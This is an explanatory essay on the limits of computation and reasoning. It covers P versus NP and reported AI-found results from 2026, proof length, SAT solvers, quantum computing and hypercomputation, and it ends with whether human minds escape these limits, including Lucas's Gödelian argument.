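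### P versus NP in December 2026

Nobody has proved whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe it doesn't, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. AI systems did settle two related questions in the autumn of 2026.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true, where the formula is built from three-part clauses such as "A or not B or C". The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some fixed c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. The exponent in the running time of Anthropic's algorithm grows more slowly than n, so for every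 c greater than 0, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. This doesn't show that P equals NP, because such a running time can still outgrow every polynomial.

OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) also has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm that achieves the stated bound stops being an exhaustive search only for formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

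The other result concerned an algebraic version of P versus NP that theorists had treated as a warm-up for the original problem since the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent are both calculated from a square grid of numbers, and their formulas are the same except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. The determinant can be calculated with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the permanent requires more than any polynomial number. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) had lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He raised it to 96 after the two proofs.

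Experts disagree about when a proof might come. Aaronson wrote that month that he felt one was "not far", according to Basu and Sabin, while Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he does not expect one in his lifetime, whether from people or machines. Fortnow also points out that the answer might matter less than it seems, because P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs handle the instances people care about.

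### A problem that is provably hard

There is no such uncertainty about the arithmetic of addition. Presburger arithmetic consists of the true statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. One of them is "for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1", which means that every number is even or odd. The theory is named after the logician who found an algorithm for it in the late 1920s.

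Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that there is a constant c greater than 0 such that, for every large enough n, any algorithm for deciding such statements takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of length n. This bound passes Lloyd's 10^120 before cn reaches 9. The theorem covers even algorithms that can make lucky guesses, and it doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

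Statements about addition can be this hard because short ones can describe multiplication by enormous numbers. Daoud and Pakhomov (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, use a method like Fischer and Rabin's to build the formulas in levels. At level 0, a formula defines multiplication by 0, 1 or 2, which needs only addition. At each later level, the formula splits a larger multiplier into a product of two smaller ones plus a remainder, and uses the previous level's formula to multiply by each of these. Each level squares the limit on the multiplier, so level n reaches 2^(2^n). The formula's length stays polynomial in n because each level is written so that the previous formula appears only once.

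Numbers this large can encode the record of a very long computation. An argument like the one about the program Contrary shows that no algorithm can predict the outcome of all such computations much faster than they run.

Fischer and Rabin proved the same bound for the length of proofs, for any set of axioms that is easy to recognise and settles every statement about addition. Some true statements about addition are therefore provable in principle, but their shortest proofs are too long for anyone to write down.

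### The Lighthill report

AI researchers had already met the combinatorial explosion in practice. In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. The resulting *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) concluded that no part of AI had produced the impact its researchers had promised. Lighthill singled out one general cause, the researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

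Theorem proving was one of Lighthill's examples. In the 1950s and early 1960s, programmers had hoped to turn the proof procedures of mathematical logic into working software. He said that combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out the gains from faster computers. The programs that worked stored a great deal of human knowledge about the type of problem, and he regarded this as a serious setback for the more extreme versions of "the AI philosophy". The British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

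In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the computer scientist McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They used the word "heuristic" for any device that reduced it, whether or not the device came from human experience. But he conceded that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

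Lighthill was right about unguided search, but he also blamed the explosion for failures that had other causes. He thought programs could learn to recognise spoken words only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. Programs trained on large amounts of recorded speech now transcribe ordinary conversation. The number of cases had exploded for the methods of 1972, but that didn't mean it would for every method. Fischer and Rabin's theorem applies to every method, but only in the worst case.

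In a 1974 lecture on "theoretical impediments" to AI, Rabin suggested that the shortest proof of a rather short sentence would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impractically long. Dean and Naibo quote the lecture in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* to support their own argument about the future of mathematics. Rabin's suggestion goes further than the theorem, which guarantees only at least one such sentence of each sufficiently large length. The theorem doesn't show how common such sentences are, or whether mathematicians would ever want to prove one.

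### Why some proofs are so long

The length of a proof also depends on what the proof system allows. Many theorem provers use resolution, which works on clauses and has a single rule: from "A or B" and "not A or C", infer "B or C". To prove a statement, the program assumes the opposite and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Expressing it in clauses takes a variable for each claim of the form "pigeon 1 is in hole 2". With 21 pigeons and 20 holes there are 420 variables, so the truth table would exceed Lloyd's limit. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of steps in even the shortest resolution proof also grows exponentially with the number of holes.

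To look for a way to place four pigeons in three holes with no two sharing a hole, a simple search tries pigeon 1 in each of the three holes, pigeon 2 in each of the remaining two and pigeon 3 in the last. This leaves no hole for pigeon 4. The search reaches this dead end 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 times, once for each arrangement of the first three pigeons. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, it would reach a dead end about 2.4 billion billion times.

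In 1976 Cook showed that a richer system, which lets a proof define new variables, needs far fewer steps. Suppose four pigeons did fit into three holes without sharing. If we remove pigeon 4 and close hole 3, any other pigeon that was in hole 3 can move to the hole pigeon 4 left, so three pigeons fit into two holes without sharing. Repeating this puts two pigeons in one hole without sharing, which is impossible.

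The proof needs a new concept, "pigeon i is in hole j after the move". It means that pigeon i was already in hole j, or that pigeon i was in hole 3 and pigeon 4 was in hole j. Resolution can work only with the original variables, so it can express this idea only by going through the cases. With the new variables, 20 holes require 19 rounds of the same argument, and the number of steps grows only polynomially. Samuel Buss later used an ordinary textbook system of logic to give short proofs that count the pigeons and the holes.

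No one knows whether some proof system has short proofs of every tautology. Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that such a system exists if and only if NP equals coNP. If none exists, then P differs from NP.

Daoud and Pakhomov give a similar example in the arithmetic of addition. They compare two sets of axioms that prove the same statements. One includes induction, the principle that a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and if, whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. The other has a separate axiom for each prime p listing the possible remainders when a number is divided by p. The statement to prove is that every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every positive number up to 2^(2^n).

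Induction gives a short proof. Zero leaves remainder 0, and adding 1 to a number either raises the remainder by 1 or resets it to 0. The same few lines work for every divisor. Without induction, any proof has to use the axiom for some prime greater than 2^(2^(n−1)), and that axiom alone is more than 2^(2^(n−1)) symbols long.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem and his letter to von Neumann

In 1936 Gödel announced that moving to a stronger system can shorten the proofs of some statements that the weaker system already proves, and that no computable function limits the saving. An argument related to his incompleteness proof shows how this can happen, using the statement "this statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10^120 symbols".

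1. If the statement had such a proof, Peano arithmetic could check that proof and so refute the statement as well. Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent. So if it is consistent, the statement has no such proof, which makes it true.
2. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement by going through every text with fewer than 10^120 symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of it. But because the statement is true, every proof of it in Peano arithmetic has at least 10^120 symbols.
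3. Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent gives a system that can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it has a proof of manageable length.

Any larger number with a short definition would work in place of 10^120, so the saving can be arbitrarily large. Adding a consistency axiom therefore makes some old theorems much easier to prove, besides making new ones provable.

Gödel returned to the length of proofs in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. He asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of length n. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* ("After the Riemann hypothesis, the algebraic version of P ≠ NP is proved", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he wrote that if this took only about n or n² steps, machines could take over all of mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

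The limit on length removes the problem of undecidability, because there are only finitely many texts with n symbols and a machine can check them all. But the number of texts grows exponentially with n, and Gödel asked whether some method could avoid checking them all. His question came 15 years before Cook's theorem and is very close to P versus NP, since a proof is evidence that a machine can check quickly. If P equals NP, a machine can find proofs of length n in polynomial time. That might still be slower than Gödel had in mind, because an algorithm that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time but would need 10^300 steps for a proof of 1,000 symbols.

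In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, including P versus NP. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls a joke from that time that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven prizes by using the result to solve the other six. Fortnow, who wrote the post, did not foresee in 2022 that in less than five years AI models would be finding new proofs themselves while P versus NP was still open.

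### How satisfiability solvers avoid most of the search

Programs called SAT solvers regularly solve formulas from chip design and software testing that have hundreds of thousands of variables or more. Most use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows from the clauses, and then guesses a value for another variable. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

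Suppose two of the clauses amount to "if A and C, then D" and "if A and C, then not D". The solver guesses that A is true, makes 30 guesses about unrelated variables, and then guesses that C is true. D now has to be both true and false. A simple search would go back and change the most recent guesses, and it could run into the same contradiction once for each combination of the 30 unrelated variables, about a billion times. The learning solver finds that the contradiction depends only on A and C. It adds the clause "not A or not C", returns to the point where it guessed A, and concludes that C is false. With the new clause, it need never try A and C together again, whatever values the other variables have.

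The new clause follows from the two original ones by resolution. So when a basic solver of this kind shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, its learned clauses form a resolution proof, and Haken's theorem applies. The solver will take exponentially long on pigeonhole formulas unless its programmers add another method, such as counting.

Formulas from engineering are usually easier than the worst case because their variables are connected in an orderly way. Suppose a formula has 1,000 variables in a row and no clause connects variables more than ten places apart. A program can move along the row and record only which settings of the latest ten variables are compatible with some choice of the earlier ones. There are at most 1,024 such settings at each place, so the program makes at most about a million entries instead of checking 2^1000 combinations. Real circuits are less tidy, but most of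 their parts connect to only a few others. McCarthy had described this use of structure in his reply to Lighthill, where he wrote that a problem solver, whether a person or a machine, has to split a problem into weakly connected parts and think about them separately.

Some formulas also have a small set of variables whose values determine nearly everything else. If 20 variables out of 100,000 do this, a solver needs to try only about a million combinations. Random formulas have no such structure, and those with three-part clauses tend to be hardest when there are about 4.3 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses a solution is easy to find, and with far more a contradiction tends to turn up sooner. Codes are difficult because cryptographers design them to have no structure that an attacker could use.

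Theorists still can't fully explain why clause learning works so well. Its worst-case running time is exponential, which is worse than that of the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Even so, Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity that no version of those algorithms will ever beat it in practice.

### What approximation can achieve

People often need only a good answer, not the best one. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. But in 1976 Nicos Christofides found a polynomial-time method whose route is at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided that a detour through another city is never shorter than going direct.

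Approximation helps more with some problems than with others. Suppose each clause in a formula contains three different variables. Setting the variables at random satisfies a given clause seven times out of eight, because only one of the eight possible settings of its variables makes it false. An algorithm can therefore easily satisfy about seven-eighths of the clauses. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction above seven-eighths, even when some setting satisfies all the clauses.

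In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which has similar consequences for a range of optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that approximating these problems even slightly better than a standard technique does is NP-hard.

Approximation works for problems such as planning delivery routes, where a route 5 per cent longer than the shortest one is still usable. It is much less useful for proofs, because a single invalid step may mean that nothing has been proved.

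### What quantum computers would change

A quantum computer can put n bits into a combination of all 2^n settings and evaluate a formula on all of them at once. But measuring the result gives only one setting, which is random without further processing. Aaronson warns at the top of his blog that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution in parallel.

In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that gradually makes the right settings more likely to appear. It needs roughly the square root of the number of steps in a brute-force search, or 2^(n/2) for n variables. Charles Bennett and others had already proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if all it can do is test candidates. Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations also applies to quantum computers, so Grover's algorithm would raise the largest possible search from about 400 variables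 to about 800.

Some problems have structure that a quantum computer can use much more effectively. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring whole numbers. A large and reliable enough quantum computer could therefore factor the 400-digit numbers that ordinary computers cannot factor in practice, and break the codes that depend on factoring. However, most experts doubt that factoring is NP-complete, and nobody has found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

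Quantum computers would not change which problems are undecidable. An ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate a quantum one, so if a quantum computer could solve the halting problem, an ordinary computer could too, which Turing proved is impossible.

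## Whether the same limits bind human reasoners

If brains are physical systems, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, then people can't solve undecidable problems either. The argument has four steps:

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy.
3. So if a person could correctly answer every instance of some decision problem, a Turing machine could too, by simulating the person.
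4. No Turing machine can do this for an undecidable problem, so no person can.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) objects that this step is only a conjecture, and that nobody can obtain the equations and starting values for a system as complex as a brain. But the argument requires only that a correct simulation exists and is accurate enough to distinguish "yes" from "no", not that anyone can write it.

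### What Turing assumed about people

Turing reached a similar conclusion in 1936 without using physics, but only for people following rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumed that a person calculating on squared paper can distinguish only finitely many symbols, take in a limited number of squares at a glance, and shift attention only a limited distance at a time. He also assumed that the person has finitely many relevant states of mind. A finite table can therefore list what the person does in every case, and a Turing machine can follow the table.

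Turing replaced the state of mind with a written note to answer possible doubts that a state of mind is anything like an arrangement of levers. The person could stop after any step, leave a note explaining how to do the next step and how to write the next note, and later continue from the note alone.

Gödel objected that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. A mathematician who learns a new concept is no longer following the same table of instructions. But a program can also modify itself as it runs and store more and more on its tape. The mind's development would therefore let people exceed Turing machines only if no program could reproduce it.

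Turing's analysis leaves open whether all thinking is rule-following. The philosopher John Searle wrote that Church's thesis trivially implies that a computer can simulate the brain. Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that such arguments are unsound. In Piccinini's view, whether inner computations explain mental capacities is an empirical question that the Church–Turing thesis does not settle.

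### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The second step of the argument is a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, a family of claims about what physical systems can do. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, call this version "bold" because it covers all finite physical systems. A "modest" version covers only systems that compute. The physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a bold version in 1985. A bold version is a claim about the laws of nature, so experiments could count against it.

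Most known physical laws fit the bold thesis, but the equation that describes waves in three dimensions may be an exception. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found starting conditions for this equation that a computer can calculate but that lead to values no computer can calculate. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that such complicated starting conditions were unlikely to arise naturally, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places.

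Randomness is another possible exception. No program can print an infinite, truly random sequence, so a universe that produces one would violate the bold thesis. But random events in the brain wouldn't help a person solve undecidable problems. If a coin-tossing machine has a better than even chance of answering each instance correctly, an ordinary machine can work through all possible sequences of tosses, of increasing length, until more than half of them have led to the same answer, which must be correct.

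Physicists have also found undecidable questions about matter. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every material of a certain idealised type, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. This limits what physicists can predict, but it doesn't let them solve the halting problem by measuring materials, because a sample's behaviour can change at an arbitrarily large size, and no algorithm can calculate that size in every case.

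Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether either the modest or the bold thesis is true.

### Proposals for hypercomputers

A hypercomputer is a device that computes something no Turing machine can. The simplest hypothetical one takes half a minute for its first step, a quarter of a minute for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on. After one minute it has completed infinitely many steps, so it can determine whether a program stops by running it.

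In relativity, time can pass at different rates for different observers, which suggests a less fanciful way to fit an endless calculation into a finite wait. In a 1987 lecture, Pitowsky imagined a mathematician who wants to know whether Fermat's last theorem is true and goes into orbit on a satellite with extreme acceleration. On Earth, the mathematician's students check the theorem one case at a time, followed by their own students, and so on forever. If they find a counterexample, they send a signal. All of this checking takes place within a finite part of the mathematician's life, so if no signal has arrived by the end of that period, the theorem is true.

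Later versions use rotating black holes instead of a satellite. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton pointed out that the signal could gain enough energy to destroy the receiver. An endless calculation may also need unlimited memory. Supporters have proposed solutions to both problems.

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects rule these schemes out. An accelerating observer feels heat, and the temperature rises with the acceleration. An observer who can't survive above some temperature can therefore gain only finite computing time per second of waiting. At room temperature, the limit would allow the gain to multiply by e (about 2.7) more than 10^14 times a second, but solving the halting problem this way requires an infinite gain. The argument doesn't cover an observer who consists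 purely of information and travels at the speed of light.

Human brains contain none of this equipment, but they might more plausibly exceed a Turing machine by using quantities that vary continuously. *Hypercomputation* (2012) quotes the logician Bruno Scarpellini as suggesting that brains may rely on analogue processes for some decisions. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that an artificial neural network whose connection strengths are exact real numbers could compute more than a Turing machine, because the infinitely many digits of one such number can encode the answers to an undecidable problem. But Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, under quite general conditions, even slight noise removes this advantage, and real neurons are noisy. Penrose has conjectured that the brain uses some other non-computable physics, which nobody has observed.

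According to *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), nobody has shown that any proposed hypercomputer could physically exist. A hypercomputer would also be hard to recognise, a concern that *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) raises about the whole debate. If a device or a person correctly said which programs stop, an ordinary program with a long enough list of answers could have given the same answers, however many there were.

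Even a brain that was a hypercomputer would have limits. *Hypercomputation* notes that no hypercomputer can solve the halting problem for machines of its own class. The argument about the program Contrary also applies to hypercomputers if Contrary has the same extra power.

### Actual people and idealised people

Actual people are weaker than Turing machines because their memories are finite. Borsten and Kim discuss the Bekenstein bound, which limits how many states a physical object can have, given its size and energy. For an object with the size and mass of a human brain, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits, far more than anyone thinks a brain stores. Any device with finite memory and no external storage is a finite automaton. No finite automaton can check whether the brackets match in texts of every length, because a long enough run of opening brackets exhausts its memory.

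Granger (2020), in *Toward the quantification of cognition*, compares human abilities with brain anatomy and the theory of grammars, and places human cognition in a class of automata much less powerful than Turing machines. People with paper and pencil can do more, because they can follow the rules of any Turing machine for as long as the paper lasts.

Undecidability rules out only a method that works for every program. A person encounters only finitely many programs in a lifetime, and no theorem prevents him or her from being right about all of them. The same is true of actual computers, so undecidability constrains only idealised reasoners.

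People also show no sign of a special ability to tell which programs stop. They took until 2024 to settle which five-state Busy Beaver machines stop, and they did it with programs and case-by-case proofs.

### Tractable cognition

Complexity theory is more relevant to human reasoners because their time is limited. Van Rooij's doctoral dissertation *Tractable cognition* starts from the fact that cognitive systems have limited space and time. It concludes that a function can describe what a mind does only if the function is feasible to compute, a claim called the tractable cognition thesis. If this is right, psychologists should reject any theory in which the brain solves an intractable problem for every possible input.

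Even if each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons could check a separate row of a truth table, together they could handle only about 36 more variables than a single neuron could.

One version of the thesis defines "feasible" as polynomial time. Another allows the time to grow very fast as long as only a small part of the problem causes the growth. Suppose a host wants to cross at most five names off a long guest list so that no two remaining guests dislike each other. The general problem, with any number in place of five, is NP-complete. But the host can pick any two guests who dislike each other and try crossing off each in turn. Repeating this creates at most 2^5, or 32, cases to check, however long the list is. If the host may cross off 50 names, there could be about a million billion cases.

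*Tractability and the computational mind* reports several cases in which the polynomial-time version fails but this looser one works. It also describes a social reasoning task whose apparent difficulty for people doesn't match its computational complexity.

One objection to the thesis is that people only behave as if they carry out the calculations in psychologists' theories. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, argue that the strength of this objection depends on what "as if" means. If people's behaviour matched an intractable function for every input, their brains would be computing that function by some method, and no method can do so efficiently for every input. If it matches only for some inputs, the theory should explain which ones.

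Another proposal is that people use shortcuts that evolution has tuned to their surroundings. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, reply that evolution would then have to find the right shortcuts, which is also intractable.

People may also face mostly easy instances of hard problems. In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues examine a theory that people draw analogies by matching the parts of one situation to the parts of another. Finding the best match is intractable in general but can be feasible when the inputs are restricted. For instance, if each situation has five objects, there are only 120 ways to pair them. This is the most convincing of the three objections, but it leaves the thesis intact because it implies that people solve the feasible cases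 of a hard problem.

If people cope with hard problems through approximations, shortcuts and easy instances, that is no reason to think machines can't, because these also help programs such as SAT solvers. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) proposes making it an axiom of physics that no physical device can solve NP problems efficiently, which would apply to brains and computers alike.

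### Measurements of human reasoning

In experiments, people reach the limits of their memory long before the limits that theorems place on reasoning matter. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded that people can keep only about four items in mind at once, in what is called working memory, if they can't rehearse or group them. In one of the best-known experiments, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel briefly showed people some coloured squares, then showed them again about a second later, sometimes with one colour changed. People could almost always tell whether a colour had changed when there were up to three squares, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number rose from four to twelve.

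People can remember far longer lists when they group the items. Around 1980, a student who was a keen runner trained for about 20 months and learned to repeat back a list of 79 digits, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. He could still repeat back only about six letters.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues wanted a task that people couldn't break into smaller parts, so they used interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a drug might help women more than men, and the size of that difference might depend on age. Understanding that pattern means considering the drug, sex and age together.

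*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) describes a study in which 30 academics used to this type of data looked at graphs of made-up variables and completed sentences describing the interactions. They were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. Some said they "kept losing information". The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, warned that workers under this kind of strain may simplify a task and make the wrong decision. The study was small and used an unusual task, but its limit of four variables is close to Cowan's estimate.

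People also make mistakes on problems that fit easily into memory. In 1966 Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." You have to turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. In early experiments with 128 people, 5 chose the right two cards, while 59 chose the cards corresponding to A and 4. A program could check all 16 possible selections almost instantly.

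The content of the rule also affects how well people do. When Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to check the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, nearly three-quarters chose the right cards. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater have argued that the usual mistake is sensible if people treat the task as gathering evidence about a general pattern, as they often have to in ordinary life. That would explain why people make the mistake, but their answers would still be wrong for the question Wason asked.

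People do much better at finding short routes through points on a page, a version of the NP-hard travelling-salesman problem. There are 181,440 possible round trips through 10 points and about 6 × 10^16 through 20, yet people typically draw a route only a few per cent longer than the shortest. Matthew Dry and colleagues tested problems with up to 120 points in 2006 and found that the time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points. People seem to use the overall shape of the layout and avoid crossing their own path, rather than search through the routes. This gives them a good route but no proof that it is the shortest. In the same year, a team of mathematicians used a computer to find a route through 85,900 points and prove that none was shorter.

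### How writing, groups and computers extend people

Writing frees people from most of the limits that Cowan and Halford measured, because someone with a notebook only needs to keep the current step in mind. Other people can also catch mistakes. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students Wason's task in 1998, 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, but 75 per cent of groups of five or six did. It probably helped that the right answer is easier to recognise than to find, so one member who sees it can convince the others.

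The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme example of this. A group is a mathematical structure that describes symmetries, such as the ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same. A simple group can't be broken down into smaller ones, much as a prime number can't be factored. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

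About 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof, which fills at least 10,000 pages in several hundred papers, most of them published between 1955 and 1983. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme of 16 steps, which let people work on separate parts. Computers also helped. In 1980 a team in Cambridge used one to construct an exception that Zvonimir Janko had predicted, as grids of 0s and 1s with 112 rows and 112 columns.

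Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but the manuscript covering one large case had gaps and its author never published it. Mathematicians relied on the incomplete proof for two decades, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled that case in 2004 in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages.

A community can no more escape undecidability than an individual can. A single Turing machine can simulate any number of people, and the messages they send one another, by advancing each person one step at a time. So if the second step of the argument at the start is true of one brain, it is also true of everyone who worked on the classification, together with their libraries and computers.

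### The same calculation by hand and by machine

Unless brains use physics that no Turing machine can simulate, the theorems apply equally to people and machines. The two differ in speed, memory and error rate, and calculations of π show how large these differences can be. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places after years of work by hand, using a formula from 1706. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson found that Shanks's digits were wrong from the 528th onwards. In 1949 the early electronic computer ENIAC used the same formula to calculate more than 2,000 correct digits in 70 hours, storing intermediate results on punched cards.

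## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds surpass machines

Turing answered the claim that logic shows minds surpass machines well before philosophers made it famous. He told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", as Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* records. He added that the theorems behind the claim don't limit the intelligence of a machine that isn't expected to be infallible.

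The halting theorem rules out a predictor that always answers and is never wrong, so a machine that sometimes errs could still answer every question. Turing asked people to judge such a machine as fairly as they judge mathematicians. When mathematicians blunder while trying new methods, their colleagues forgive them and let them try again, but Turing thought people would not do the same for a machine.

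A machine that may correct itself can eventually give the right answer about whether any given program ever stops. It first answers "never", then runs the program and changes its answer to "stops" if the program stops. But as long as the answer is still "never", nobody can tell whether it is final. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied such trial-and-error procedures in 1965.

Turing came back to the subject in his 1950 paper, where he called it the "mathematical objection". An examiner who knows how a machine works can construct a question about another machine that the first one will answer wrongly or not at all. Turing accepted that this would make the examiner feel superior. He didn't think the feeling meant much, since people often give wrong answers too, and the examiner has beaten only one machine when a different one might answer the question correctly.

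### Lucas's argument

Lucas's 1961 paper turned the objection into an argument against mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine. It has five steps:

1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of a person's mind. The arithmetic it can establish then corresponds to the theorems of a formal system, F.
2. The person can do arithmetic and is consistent, so F includes arithmetic and is consistent.
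3. By Gödel's first theorem, F can't prove its own Gödel sentence, so the machine can never produce that sentence as a truth.
4. The person can follow Gödel's proof and see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

Lucas regarded this as a way to refute any machine that a mechanist might propose, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A mechanist could add to the machine its Gödel sentence, or a routine that generates infinitely many such sentences, but the result is always a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

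In 1962 C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but anyone else can assert it without contradiction. So other people can consistently assert a truth that Lucas can't, but nobody would conclude that their minds are of a different kind from his. Whiteley's example suggests that step 5 proves less than it seems to, but most critics have focused on step 4.

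### Knowing that a system is consistent

Gödel's proof shows only that F's Gödel sentence is true if F is consistent. Putnam raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared. F can itself prove the statement "if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true", so up to this point the person has proved nothing that the machine can't. To surpass the machine, the person has to know that F is consistent.

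Seeing that a system's Gödel sentence is true is no easier than seeing that the system is consistent. Feferman points out in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that Peano arithmetic proves the Gödel sentence equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent.

People are not reliable judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a system of logic that seemed obviously correct to him, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1901. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence. Since that sentence amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system", it is false. Anyone who trusted Frege's axioms and followed Lucas's argument would have wrongly concluded that the Gödel sentence of Frege's system was true.

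Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example of a system whose consistency is hard to judge. The system is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, added as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a universal arithmetic statement. If it were false, one could verify a counterexample in Peano arithmetic, and the combined system would be inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. The system is therefore consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was.

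The same construction works for every universal arithmetic statement. A person who could always tell whether a system was consistent could therefore tell which of these statements were true, and so which programs never stop. No machine can do that. Koellner concludes that anyone who assumes people have this ability has already assumed that people are not machines.

One of Lucas's replies was that people can prove a system consistent from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic in 1936. But such a proof uses principles that go beyond the system, and Lucas conceded that someone could question whether those principles are consistent. It also isn't clear how a person could prove all of their own reasoning consistent from outside it.

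He also denied that people could be inconsistent machines. He called their contradictions mistakes rather than "set policies", because people usually give up one side when they notice. An inconsistent machine, he thought, would affirm both sides and could end up asserting anything. This is true of a machine that prints every consequence of its axioms in classical logic, but a program can also look for contradictions and withdraw the assumptions that led to them. Some logics also stop a contradiction from implying everything else.

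Lucas's most interesting reply is that the mechanist has to supply the missing premise. Someone who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be willing to say whether it is consistent. If it isn't, Lucas thinks the proposal fails at once. If the mechanist says it is, Lucas can accept the mechanist's word and infer that the machine's Gödel sentence is true.

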